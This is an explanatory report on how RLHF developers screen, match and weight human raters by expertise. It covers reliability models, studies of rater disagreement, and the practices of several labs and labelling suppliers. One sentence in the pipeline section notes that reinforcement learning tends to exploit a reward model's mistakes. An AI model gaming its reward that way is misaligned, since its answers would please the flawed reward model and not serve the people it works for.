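# Matching human raters to feedback tasks by expertise and interest

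## Why might it matter who judges which answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. In the most common version, a rater (also called an annotator, labeler or teacher) reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these picks and train the model to produce the kind of answer that people chose. Raters differ a good deal in what they know and care about, but most RLHF methods treat them as interchangeable. The data might improve if each question went to a rater who knows its subject, or is at least interested in it.

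Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Answer A curtly warns against combining the two because of the danger of bleeding, and suggests asking a doctor about another painkiller. Answer B is longer and kinder, and recommends taking ibuprofen with food. A pharmacist rating the two answers knows about the bleeding risk and picks A. A generalist, a capable crowdworker with no medical training, may well pick B.

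### From a click to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. Then they collect comparisons, in which a rater chooses between two candidate answers to the same prompt. The recorded choice is called a preference label. The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. That is true of the warfarin question too, but comparing the answers can still be difficult.

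If several raters judged the same comparison, the developers usually merge their labels by majority vote. They then train a reward model on the labels, typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Training widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original, because without it training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups both approaches under "preference fine-tuning". Either way, the labels affect how the model answers prompts that no rater saw. If raters choose kind, wrong answers over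 curt, correct ones often enough, the model will learn to favour such answers on other topics as well as warfarin.

A developer can act on the differences between raters at three points.

- **Screening** decides who may join the group at all. The developer might admit only licensed pharmacists, or only people who pass a reading test.
- **Matching** decides who in the group judges what. The warfarin question goes to the pharmacist, and the generalist gets a request for a birthday poem.
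- **Weighting** comes after the labels are in. Both raters have judged the warfarin pair, and the developer lets the pharmacist's label count for more in the reward model.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each rater a separate reliability number for each category of question, and uses these numbers both to choose whom to ask and to fit the reward model. The method makes the strong assumption that these numbers are already known.

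### A model of fallible choice

The reliability number comes from the standard model of how raters choose. Let the gap be the true reward of answer A minus the true reward of answer B. Then

P(prefer A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·gap))

where β, the reliability parameter, is zero or more. At β = 0 the rater flips a coin. As β grows, the rater picks the better answer almost every time. Take a gap of 1. A generalist with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time, and a pharmacist with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

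The size of the gap in quality between the two answers matters as much as β does. When the answers are nearly equal, with a gap of 0.1, the pharmacist is right 57% of the time and the generalist 51%, so the pharmacist's time is mostly wasted. At a gap of 3, the generalist is already right 82% of the time. If the model is roughly right, expertise helps most at intermediate gaps, where one answer is clearly better but it takes some knowledge of the subject to see that.

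The developer can also use the formula to weight labels by rater. The usual fit (the Bradley-Terry model) sets β = 1 for every rater. If the developer uses individual values instead, each label influences the reward model in proportion to its rater's β, at least at the start of training, when the reward model scores both answers alike. At that point, the pharmacist's label has six times the influence of the generalist's.

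In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with both the rater and the comparison. They define expertise as the ability to assess something reliably according to one's underlying preferences. So the pharmacist can have a high β on warfarin and an ordinary one on poems. Matching is worth considering because of this variation. If some people were better raters at everything, screening would be enough. Raters may also have a higher β on subjects they care about because they read more carefully, but this is a guess about people and not part of the model.

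In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) observe that almost all deployed systems assume a single rater with fixed noise, even though three of the best-known RLHF papers reported disagreement between 23% and 37% of the time. They also cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single β can reproduce the choices of a mixed group. For example, if the pharmacist and the generalist each provide half the labels, the better answer wins 79% of the time at a gap of 1. A single rater with β = 1.31 would produce the same figure, but at a gap of 2 that rater would pick the better answer 93% of the time and the pair only 86%. A reward model that assumes one β will therefore get some of the gaps wrong, however many labels it has.

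The bigger of two doubtful assumptions in this model is that all raters share one true reward and differ only in how reliably they perceive it. Freedman and colleagues adopt this assumption openly and leave differences in values to other work. It seems reasonable when the question is whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but much weaker when the question is whether a frightened patient needs a kind answer or a short one. If it fails, a system that infers reliability from agreement will misclassify raters with unusual tastes as incompetent. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a model of rater competence meant to avoid this, and warns that existing models treat consensus as correct and so risk dropping valid labels from minorities.

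The other assumption, that β can't fall below zero, gets less attention. It means every rater in the model is at least as likely to be right as wrong, and enough independent votes will find the better answer. But raters who lack the relevant knowledge may be wrong more often than right. If most people who don't know about bleeding prefer B for its warmth and length, the generalist might pick A only 40% of the time. A majority vote of five such generalists, voting independently, would then be right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. No value of β the model allows describes this rater, yet the choice of rater matters most in this case.

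### Why raters disagree

The best evidence on real disagreement comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*. They took two datasets built mostly on real users' requests and recovered the individual labels behind the published, merged ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, some of them subject experts. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each. They called a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out cases where everyone was close to indifferent. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons diverged.

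They then read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories within four classes. One comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
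| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common category in both datasets, and a pharmacist is no better qualified than anyone else to judge how long an answer should be or whether it needs bullet points. Subject knowledge most obviously helps with the last category, errors, which raters may miss or weigh differently. But that category appears in only about one in seven diverging comparisons in MultiPref and one in four in HelpSteer2. Knowledge might also help a bit with complexity, or with working out what an ambiguous question meant.

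These figures don't necessarily mean that matching by expertise addresses a minor problem, because they count only comparisons on which raters disagreed. If four generalists all prefer the kind answer about ibuprofen, the comparison is excluded, so this method can't detect errors that all the raters miss. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text rather than asking the raters, and agreement between the three researchers who did the sorting was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was just under 0.6 in both datasets).

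### Noise, values and empty answers

Disagreement between raters can be split into label noise, which would vanish if each rater had full knowledge and paid full attention, and differences of values, which would remain. The generalist who picks B because he has never heard of the bleeding risk contributes noise. Two pharmacists who both know the risk, but disagree about whether a curt warning is better than a gentle one, differ in values. Choosing better raters can reduce noise, but when raters differ in values, selection only changes whose values end up in the model, which raises the problem of selection bias.

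Other papers separate noise from meaningful disagreement in slightly different ways. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes systematic disagreement from random disagreement caused by passing inattention or fatigue. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as errors, and everything that reflects real ambiguity or subjectivity as variation worth keeping. Neither distinction clearly accounts for a careful, well-rested generalist who is misinformed, and whose mistake is systematic but still noise for the purpose of choosing raters.

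Ordinary preference data can't separate raters' random inconsistency from persistent disagreement between them, according to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026), a theoretical paper with synthetic experiments. Suppose raters split evenly on a comparison. They may all be choosing at random, they may belong to two firm camps of equal size, or they may all think the answers tie but have no way to say so. If each anonymous rater answers once, all three cases produce identical data. Asking the same rater twice helps, because raters who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, while members of firm camps never do. In general, the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater gives conflicting answers, equals half the persistent disagreement (the variance between raters in their average choice). Identifying the hidden ties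 requires an "I can't choose" button.

Repeating a question doesn't show whether a rater's answer comes from ignorance or values, though. A generalist who firmly believes that ibuprofen is harmless will pick B every time, and on this measure he looks just like someone with different values. Saravanan and colleagues themselves decline to treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism. To separate ignorance from values, you would have to inform the rater and ask again. There is little evidence so far that watching how raters read would help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to see how much of each answer they read, and found no link in its data between reading less and disagreeing more.

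Some labels may reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had scored near-identical material more than once. They found 683 pairs of such scores in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. More expertise seems unlikely to give raters a stable view of what score a greeting deserves.

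In their second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may not be more accurate, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened for it with a questionnaire about those traits.

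### Four meanings of "better data"

The claim that a way of choosing raters gives better data can mean at least four things: that the labels agree with a known truth, that the raters agree with one another, that the resulting reward model is more accurate, or that the final language model is better. A method that improves one of these often doesn't improve the others.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. If five generalists all choose the kind but incorrect answer to a medication question, their agreement is perfect. If pharmacists replace two of them, agreement falls but the labels improve. Agreement also depends on how the developer recruited the raters. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report 76% agreement for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's, but by their account OpenAI had screened for agreement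 and Anthropic for writing skill. The difference between the two numbers therefore doesn't show whose labels were better.

Reward-model accuracy is usually the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model ranks the two answers as the human label does. If the labels are wrong, a reward model can reproduce the errors and still score well. Accuracy can also hide differences in how reward models handle disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters split as when they agreed. They then trained a version that predicts a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. On MultiPref, its accuracy was almost the same as the standard model's (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was noticeably better at telling split comparisons from agreed ones. It scored 0.615 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the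 standard model scored 0.458.

The last step, from an accurate reward model to a good language model, can fail. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast improvement, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also needs them to be spread out. A reward model that always scores the safe answer a thousandth of a point above the dangerous one is perfectly accurate but gives training almost no signal. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with one that is wrong about nearly everything. In their experiments, on models of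 up to 8 billion parameters, less accurate reward models sometimes produced better results, and a reward model that worked well for one language model could work poorly for another.

Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that ranks answers wrongly will eventually make the language model worse. But a study which finds that pharmacists give more correct labels has shown only that the labels improve. Showing that the reward model and the language model also improve requires separate evidence.

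### What the rater is there for

Even "agreement with the truth" assumes there is a truth the rater should be tracking. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers ask raters to do three different jobs, mostly without saying which. Choosing raters by expertise means something different for each job.

On the **extension** model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The right rater is whoever best reproduces the designers' judgement, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike. Knowledge of pharmacy has no value in itself on this model, but it becomes relevant if the designers want answers about drugs to be medically correct. Coyne allows for this case, saying that designers who aim to track an outside standard should pick raters who can track it.

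On the **evidence** model, a rater's judgement is a reason to believe something, and it can change designers' minds. If the matter is factual, expertise is the right criterion, and designers may even exclude people who lack it. Coyne's example is whether a model's statement about medication dosage is correct. But raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it would find an answer offensive. For that, designers need a representative group, as in an opinion poll. The raters don't need special qualifications, and high agreement among them is no longer a sign of quality, because the spread of opinion is what designers are trying to measure.

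On the **authority** model, raters settle a question because of who they are, somewhat as a jury or a small legislature does. Their authority comes from being selected at random or as a representative sample. A panel of pharmacists can't have this authority over the public, however much its members know, because selecting for expertise would remove the only reason to defer to the panel.

The rater's job depends on the question, and one answer can raise several questions. Whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin is a factual question, so the pharmacist should judge it. Coyne would mostly let the designers decide whether the chatbot should sound brisk or warm. Whether a chatbot should give individual medical advice at all looks more like a question for the public, though people will disagree about that too. He recommends dividing judgements along these lines, with separate raters, instructions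 and checks for each part.

Matching raters to tasks seems right in principle only for a developer with money to spend, because more parts require more labels. The ordinary comparison also works against the idea.

A rater who chooses between A and B judges everything about the answers at once, so the pharmacist's label reflects taste in tone as well as knowledge of bleeding risks. Raters could judge correctness and tone separately, but someone must then decide how much each should count towards the final reward. Coyne leaves that open, noting that designers could set the weights themselves, seek evidence about them, or let the public decide.

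## How do AI developers choose and assign their raters?

Developers often describe the tests they used to screen raters, but seldom explain why they assigned a given comparison to one rater rather than another. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers typically screen raters for the necessary skills and keep those who often agree with experts. In OpenAI's early projects, the experts were the researchers themselves.

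### Screening in the early projects

The best-documented screening test is the four-part one used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data.

- Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material. The researchers measured how often these flags agreed with their own.
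- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, but wanted a team that could cover many of them between its members.

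OpenAI's researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a writing score of 6, then made the final choice subjectively. None of the test's four parts covered knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. The test mostly measured whether candidates judged answers the way the researchers did, which makes sense if raters are meant to stand in for the designers, as in Coyne's extension model.

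InstructGPT also used a weak form of matching, in which OpenAI generally told raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. Skipping doesn't by itself send the task to someone qualified. Some raters instead used a translation service for simple instructions in foreign languages. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion when a rater judged something they should have skipped.

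It's hard to say what the screening achieved. The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers who hadn't taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The 72.6% figure is therefore poor evidence for the test. The comparison doesn't prove that screening was useless, though, because the two groups may have judged different material and the test looked for sensitivity to harmful text as well as agreement.

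Ouyang and colleagues also checked how much the choice of rater mattered within the screened group. They split the raters into five sets and trained reward models on the labels from four. The models predicted the fifth set's labels with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters whose labels had gone into training. On average, then, OpenAI could swap one screened rater for another without losing much. However, about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where subject knowledge probably matters less, so this average is weak evidence about who should judge the warfarin question.

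Anthropic screened raters by spot-checking their writing, which was simpler than measuring the quality of their labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They started with US-based Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "master" qualification, and looked closely at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and vetted some Upwork freelancers in a similar way.

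Bai and colleagues chose not to filter raters by agreement, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked one. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, they found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. OpenAI's 72.6%, by contrast, is how often raters agreed with each other.

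Anthropic's setup included something like matching by interest. Each crowdworker started a conversation on any topic they liked, then chose between two answers at every turn, so raters judged answers to their own questions. This helps because raters know what they meant to ask, while someone reading a stranger's prompt has to guess. But people often ask about things they don't know, and a crowdworker who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, for example, probably isn't a pharmacist. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers with broken web links.

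### Teaching raters the subject

A developer can also teach its raters what they need to know. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) hired raters through Upwork and two labelling companies to compare summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They gave the raters paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these, raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The training also screened raters, since only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

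The instructions for Reddit text described the site and translated its slang. Those for news gave less weight to flowing sentences, because the original human summaries had been bullet points. This kind of teaching works for knowledge that fits into a few pages, such as Reddit slang, but not for a subject like pharmacology.

The project's website could give different raters different sets of comparisons, which matching requires. But the description of the website doesn't suggest that comparisons were assigned by subject knowledge, so this case counts as screening. An earlier project had some of the information needed for matching. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale checked raters with benchmark items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and took account of its confidence in a rater's labels for a particular category. Scale could in principle have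 used such estimates to decide who should judge each category, but the process as described was quality control rather than screening or matching.

Stiennon and colleagues also reported one of the few tests of how rater selection affects a reward model. Leaving out labels from raters with lower agreement rates didn't help. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. This counts against very strict screening by agreement, though less strongly than it seems to, because the raters with lower agreement had already passed the training stage and leaving out their labels also made the dataset smaller.

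Agreement with researchers can be a misleading standard for judging raters. On summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. A rater who disagrees with the researchers may therefore just have disagreed with whichever researcher did the labelling.

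### Specialist pools

The clearest published case of matching is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided about 40,000 comparisons into four subsets and had a different pool of raters judge each subset. Three of the pools had an extra entry requirement, so the method combined screening with matching.

| Pool | Comparisons | Extra requirement | Supplier | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Raters in the US |
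|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI | 0.896 | 57% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | 0.894 | 59% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | 0.897 | 25% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | 0.857 | 6% |

More than 6,400 people took part. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

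The matching is coarse. The STEM pool covers fields from biology to bridge-building, and its entry requirement doesn't show whether chemists judged the chemistry questions. Tasks can also fall between pools. Raters outside the Code pool had to flag any task that required real coding ability, and under the guidelines, flagged tasks go unrated. A coding question in the General subset was therefore dropped from it, and the guidelines don't mention passing it to a programmer. The dataset has no comparisons that need two kinds of expertise, such as a coding question in Korean.

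The biggest gap is advice on medical, legal, financial and insurance matters. Under the guidelines, raters in every pool had to flag requests for such advice, so even a pharmacist would not have rated the warfarin question. The most prominent example of matching by expertise therefore leaves out several of the subjects where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

The high kappa values don't show that the specialists judged well. Three to five people scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. If five raters give −2, −2, −2, −1 and 3, the filter keeps the three scores of −2. It drops the 3 whether it came from a careless rater or from the only one who noticed a dangerous mistake.

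Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to this filtering, along with recruitment and quality control. The dataset's predecessor, HelpSteer2, had a similar kappa of 0.878, even though Zhang and colleagues found frequent disagreement in its individual labels. In the newer dataset, agreement was as high in the General pool, whose raters needed no special qualification, as in the STEM and Code pools.

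Differences between pools don't necessarily come from expertise either. Raters in the Multilingual pool mostly gave mild preferences, while the other three pools mostly gave firm ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train its raters to judge more decisively than Translated does, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Requiring coding experience also coincided with a large change in where raters lived, as the table shows. About 20% of the Code pool was in India and 15% in Egypt, compared with about 3% and almost none of the General pool.

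Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, about ten percentage points above earlier reported results. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from matching, because the new data also had different prompts and answers, and more than four times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2's preference data.

### Buying expertise

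Many developers get their raters from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit people with degrees or professional experience. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through such suppliers, even though they had the strongest language models. They infer that specialists' labels remain valuable. The hiring is decent evidence that the companies expect to benefit from specialists, but much weaker evidence that they actually benefit or that they give each specialist comparisons from their own field.

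When suppliers say they match raters to work, they can mean several things. According to Wang and colleagues, Translated matches raters with jobs on its platform to spare them unpaid time looking for work, which is a different goal from finding the best judge for each comparison. Scale says its pay takes into account the project, the skills and expertise it requires, and the local cost of living. This suggests that Scale recruits by expertise for whole projects, but it could still assign tasks within a project at random.

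Workers' accounts suggest that poorly paid training might make finer matching difficult. Scale's platform Outlier has advertised lower rates for a project's onboarding period, and according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, onboarding may be unpaid. The sociologist Milagros Miceli argues there that outsourcing companies present training as a qualification, although most of what workers learn is useless on other projects. If she's right, a chemist may have to repeat badly paid training to move to a project with more chemistry, and might reasonably decide not to move.

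More public detail exists about the people who rate Google's AI products, many of whom work for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic had two tiers of raters in the US. Workers said generalist raters started at $16 an hour and "super raters" at $21, according to a Guardian passage reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Super raters needed a master's degree or a PhD, according to a WIRED report that Slashdot quoted, and were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields.

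This is screening by credential. A doctorate in history is a sign of general ability, but it doesn't help much with drug interactions, and these accounts don't mention any rule that sent history questions to the historians. The Nation (2025) describes one of the first 25 super raters, who found his background in education relevant because he often graded and rewrote the model's answers. His skill at marking would be useful on almost any subject. He also recalled that by the summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and then turned to staffing agencies for more, which would not have made careful assignment easier.

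Other workers described assignments well outside their knowledge. A Bloomberg report based on interviews with six Google contract workers, quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, found that raters without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Six people can't show how common this was. Three minutes is hardly enough for a generalist to look up a drug interaction, so if these accounts are accurate, raters with the shortest deadlines lacked both the knowledge to judge such answers and the time to acquire it.

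### Google's rule on skipping

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting these raters skip prompts because they lacked expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Under the old guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. The new ones reportedly read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

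One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". On this view, the new rule ended a simple form of matching that the old rule had provided.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other matters, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson defended the new wording, saying it needn't make Gemini less accurate because raters would judge only what they understood. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark for factual accuracy. It checks answers against the material supplied with a question, so it wouldn't catch a false claim about warfarin if the user hadn't supplied a document about the drug.

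Google's defence is reasonable if raters score style and accuracy separately and someone reads their notes. A generalist can tell whether an answer about ibuprofen is clearly written, and after reading the note, Google could ignore the rest of the rating or send the question to a pharmacist. The defence is much weaker if raters have to give one overall verdict, because they then base the whole label on the parts they understood. Engadget's account doesn't make clear whether raters gave separate scores or a single verdict, or what Google did with the notes.

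How much the rule matters also depends on what the ratings are for. In a 2025 statement to the Guardian, reported in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google again denied that the ratings directly affect its models. If so, the raters were evaluating Gemini rather than producing preference labels for a reward model, and their mistakes would mislead Google about how well Gemini performs. But evaluation and training may not be fully separate. According to the WIRED report, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Raters' errors could then affect the score of every answer the system rates.

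The old rule also had a serious weakness, as did OpenAI's. Skipping only helps when raters know they lack the expertise a question needs. The generalist who has never heard of the bleeding risk sees an ordinary question about a sore knee and has no reason to skip it. A system that assigned raters by the subject of the question wouldn't depend on them noticing what they don't know. It's unclear whether Google's new rule is still in force.

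### What developers don't publish

Outsiders usually can't find out how many comparisons raters skip, whether someone else then judges the skipped ones, or whether a rater with a chemistry degree gets more chemistry questions than her colleagues do. Published labels have often been filtered or merged, which hides the cases where a specialist disagreed with everyone else. Outsiders can't learn these things from statements about hiring either, because a company can recruit thousands of people with doctorates and then assign comparisons at random.

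No major developer seems to have published a direct comparison of labels from matched and unmatched raters. Such a test wouldn't be very hard to run. For example, pharmacists and generalists could each judge the same thousand comparisons about medicines, and the developer could train one reward model on each group's labels. Since the prompts, the answers and the number of labels would be the same, a consistent difference between the reward models would have to come from the raters. The filtering test by Stiennon and colleagues came fairly close, but it removed weaker raters' labels without having better raters judge those comparisons.

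## How can a system tell what a rater knows or cares about?

To match raters to comparisons, a developer needs to estimate how reliable each rater is on each subject, and perhaps which subjects each rater would like to work on. The developer can't observe either directly and has to infer them from the rater's degree, self-reports, answers to test questions, rate of agreement with other raters, past writing and choice of tasks. Most research on how to do this comes from crowdsourcing and from academic peer review, where conferences have to find qualified reviewers for thousands of papers.

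### Credentials and self-reports

A credential shows that someone once met a standard in a broad field. It's easy to check, and it doesn't depend on what the other raters think, which matters a lot. But it's coarse. A pharmacist who left the profession twenty years ago has the same degree as one who dispensed warfarin this morning. And a patient who has taken warfarin for a decade may know that it interacts with ibuprofen without having any certificate.

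General survey profiles are even weaker evidence of what a rater knows or cares about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes participants' demographics, location and familiarity with language models. *PRISM-X* (2026) reproduces the profile of a retired man aged 55 to 64 with a vocational education, who wrote that people achieve more when they work together. The profile doesn't show whether he was, for example, a pharmacy technician or a plumber. *Drift* (2025), which uses the same data to personalise models, warns that the profiles people give may not match the preferences they show when scoring answers.

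Self-reports can be much more detailed. For *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023), Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues asked 58 computer scientists to recall papers they had read in the past year and rate how well qualified they were to review each one. The scale ran from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect) in steps of 0.25. Asking about papers people had already read was a good idea because readers know which parts they couldn't follow.

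Self-reported expertise works less well for paid raters. The researchers gained nothing by exaggerating, but a crowdworker may get more or better-paid work by claiming to know medicine. Honest raters can also overrate themselves because they don't know what they're missing, which is also why they don't skip questions they should.

### Stated interests, choices and bids

Developers can ask raters which subjects they like, but people differ in how many labels they choose. In *PaRe*, Anjum, Gong and colleagues (2019) quote the organisers of a conference where many authors gave their paper a single topic keyword and others gave more than six. The organisers ended up assigning papers by hand.

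Past task choices are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rater may pick medical questions because she's a nurse, because she's worried about her own health, or because the answers are short. Instructions also affect what raters choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which participants first judged answers to prepared prompts and then wrote their own prompts. The researchers guided them to talk about something related to their values, as PRISM had done, so their choice of subjects partly reflects that guidance.

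Conferences often let reviewers bid by looking through the submissions and marking the ones they would like to review. Bids are more specific than keywords, but Stelmakh and colleagues point out that they mix expertise with willingness and are based on a very brief look at each paper. Some reviewers have also colluded by bidding for each other's papers. For preference labels, bidding on individual comparisons is impractical because reading one closely enough to bid on it takes almost as long as judging it. Raters would have to bid on subjects or batches instead.

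None of these signals measures knowledge. A bid may still be useful if people judge more carefully when they like the subject, though that is a separate claim.

Conferences could also ask reviewers, after they finish a review, how qualified they were to write it. Stelmakh and colleagues consider these answers accurate but incomplete, because they cover only the papers each reviewer was assigned. A system for matching raters to tasks could have the same gap. If it never sends medical questions to a crowdworker who used to be a nurse, its records will never show that she's good at them.

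### Test questions

The most direct way to measure expertise is to mix in comparisons whose right answer the developer already knows. If the pharmacist gets 95% of the medical ones right and the generalist gets 62%, the developer can estimate each rater's medical expertise without relying on self-assessments.

Someone who knows the subject has to write those questions. This means finding an expert first, but one pharmacist can write a test that thousands of raters take. The questions also have to be the right difficulty, because a pharmacist hardly does better than a generalist when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. The best questions have an attractive wrong answer, such as the kindly worded advice to take ibuprofen with food.

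Test questions work only where there is a right answer. A developer can test whether a rater knows about drug interactions, but not whether the rater has the correct view on how warm a chatbot should be. If the developer reuses questions too often, raters may also recognise them or share the answers.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Test questions are expensive, so many systems estimate reliability from ordinary labels instead. The classic approach is an iterative method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates when nobody knew the true answers.

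1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each rater errs.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters who err less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Dawid and Skene's full model estimates, for each rater, a separate rate for every kind of mistake. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, a single accuracy per rater is usually enough.

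Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same ten comparisons. They all agree on three. On the other seven, two of them outvote the third, who is Ana once, Ben twice and Cleo four times. Measured against the majority, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, or odds of 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1.

In the comparison where Ana was outvoted, the odds that she was right are 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, or a 60% chance, if both answers were equally likely to be better and the raters err independently. The second guess therefore replaces the majority's choice with Ana's. Recalculating the accuracies with the new probabilities, still without using any correct answers, gives 89% for Ana, 76% for Ben and 50% for Cleo. On the next pass, the chance that Ana was right in that comparison rises to 72%.

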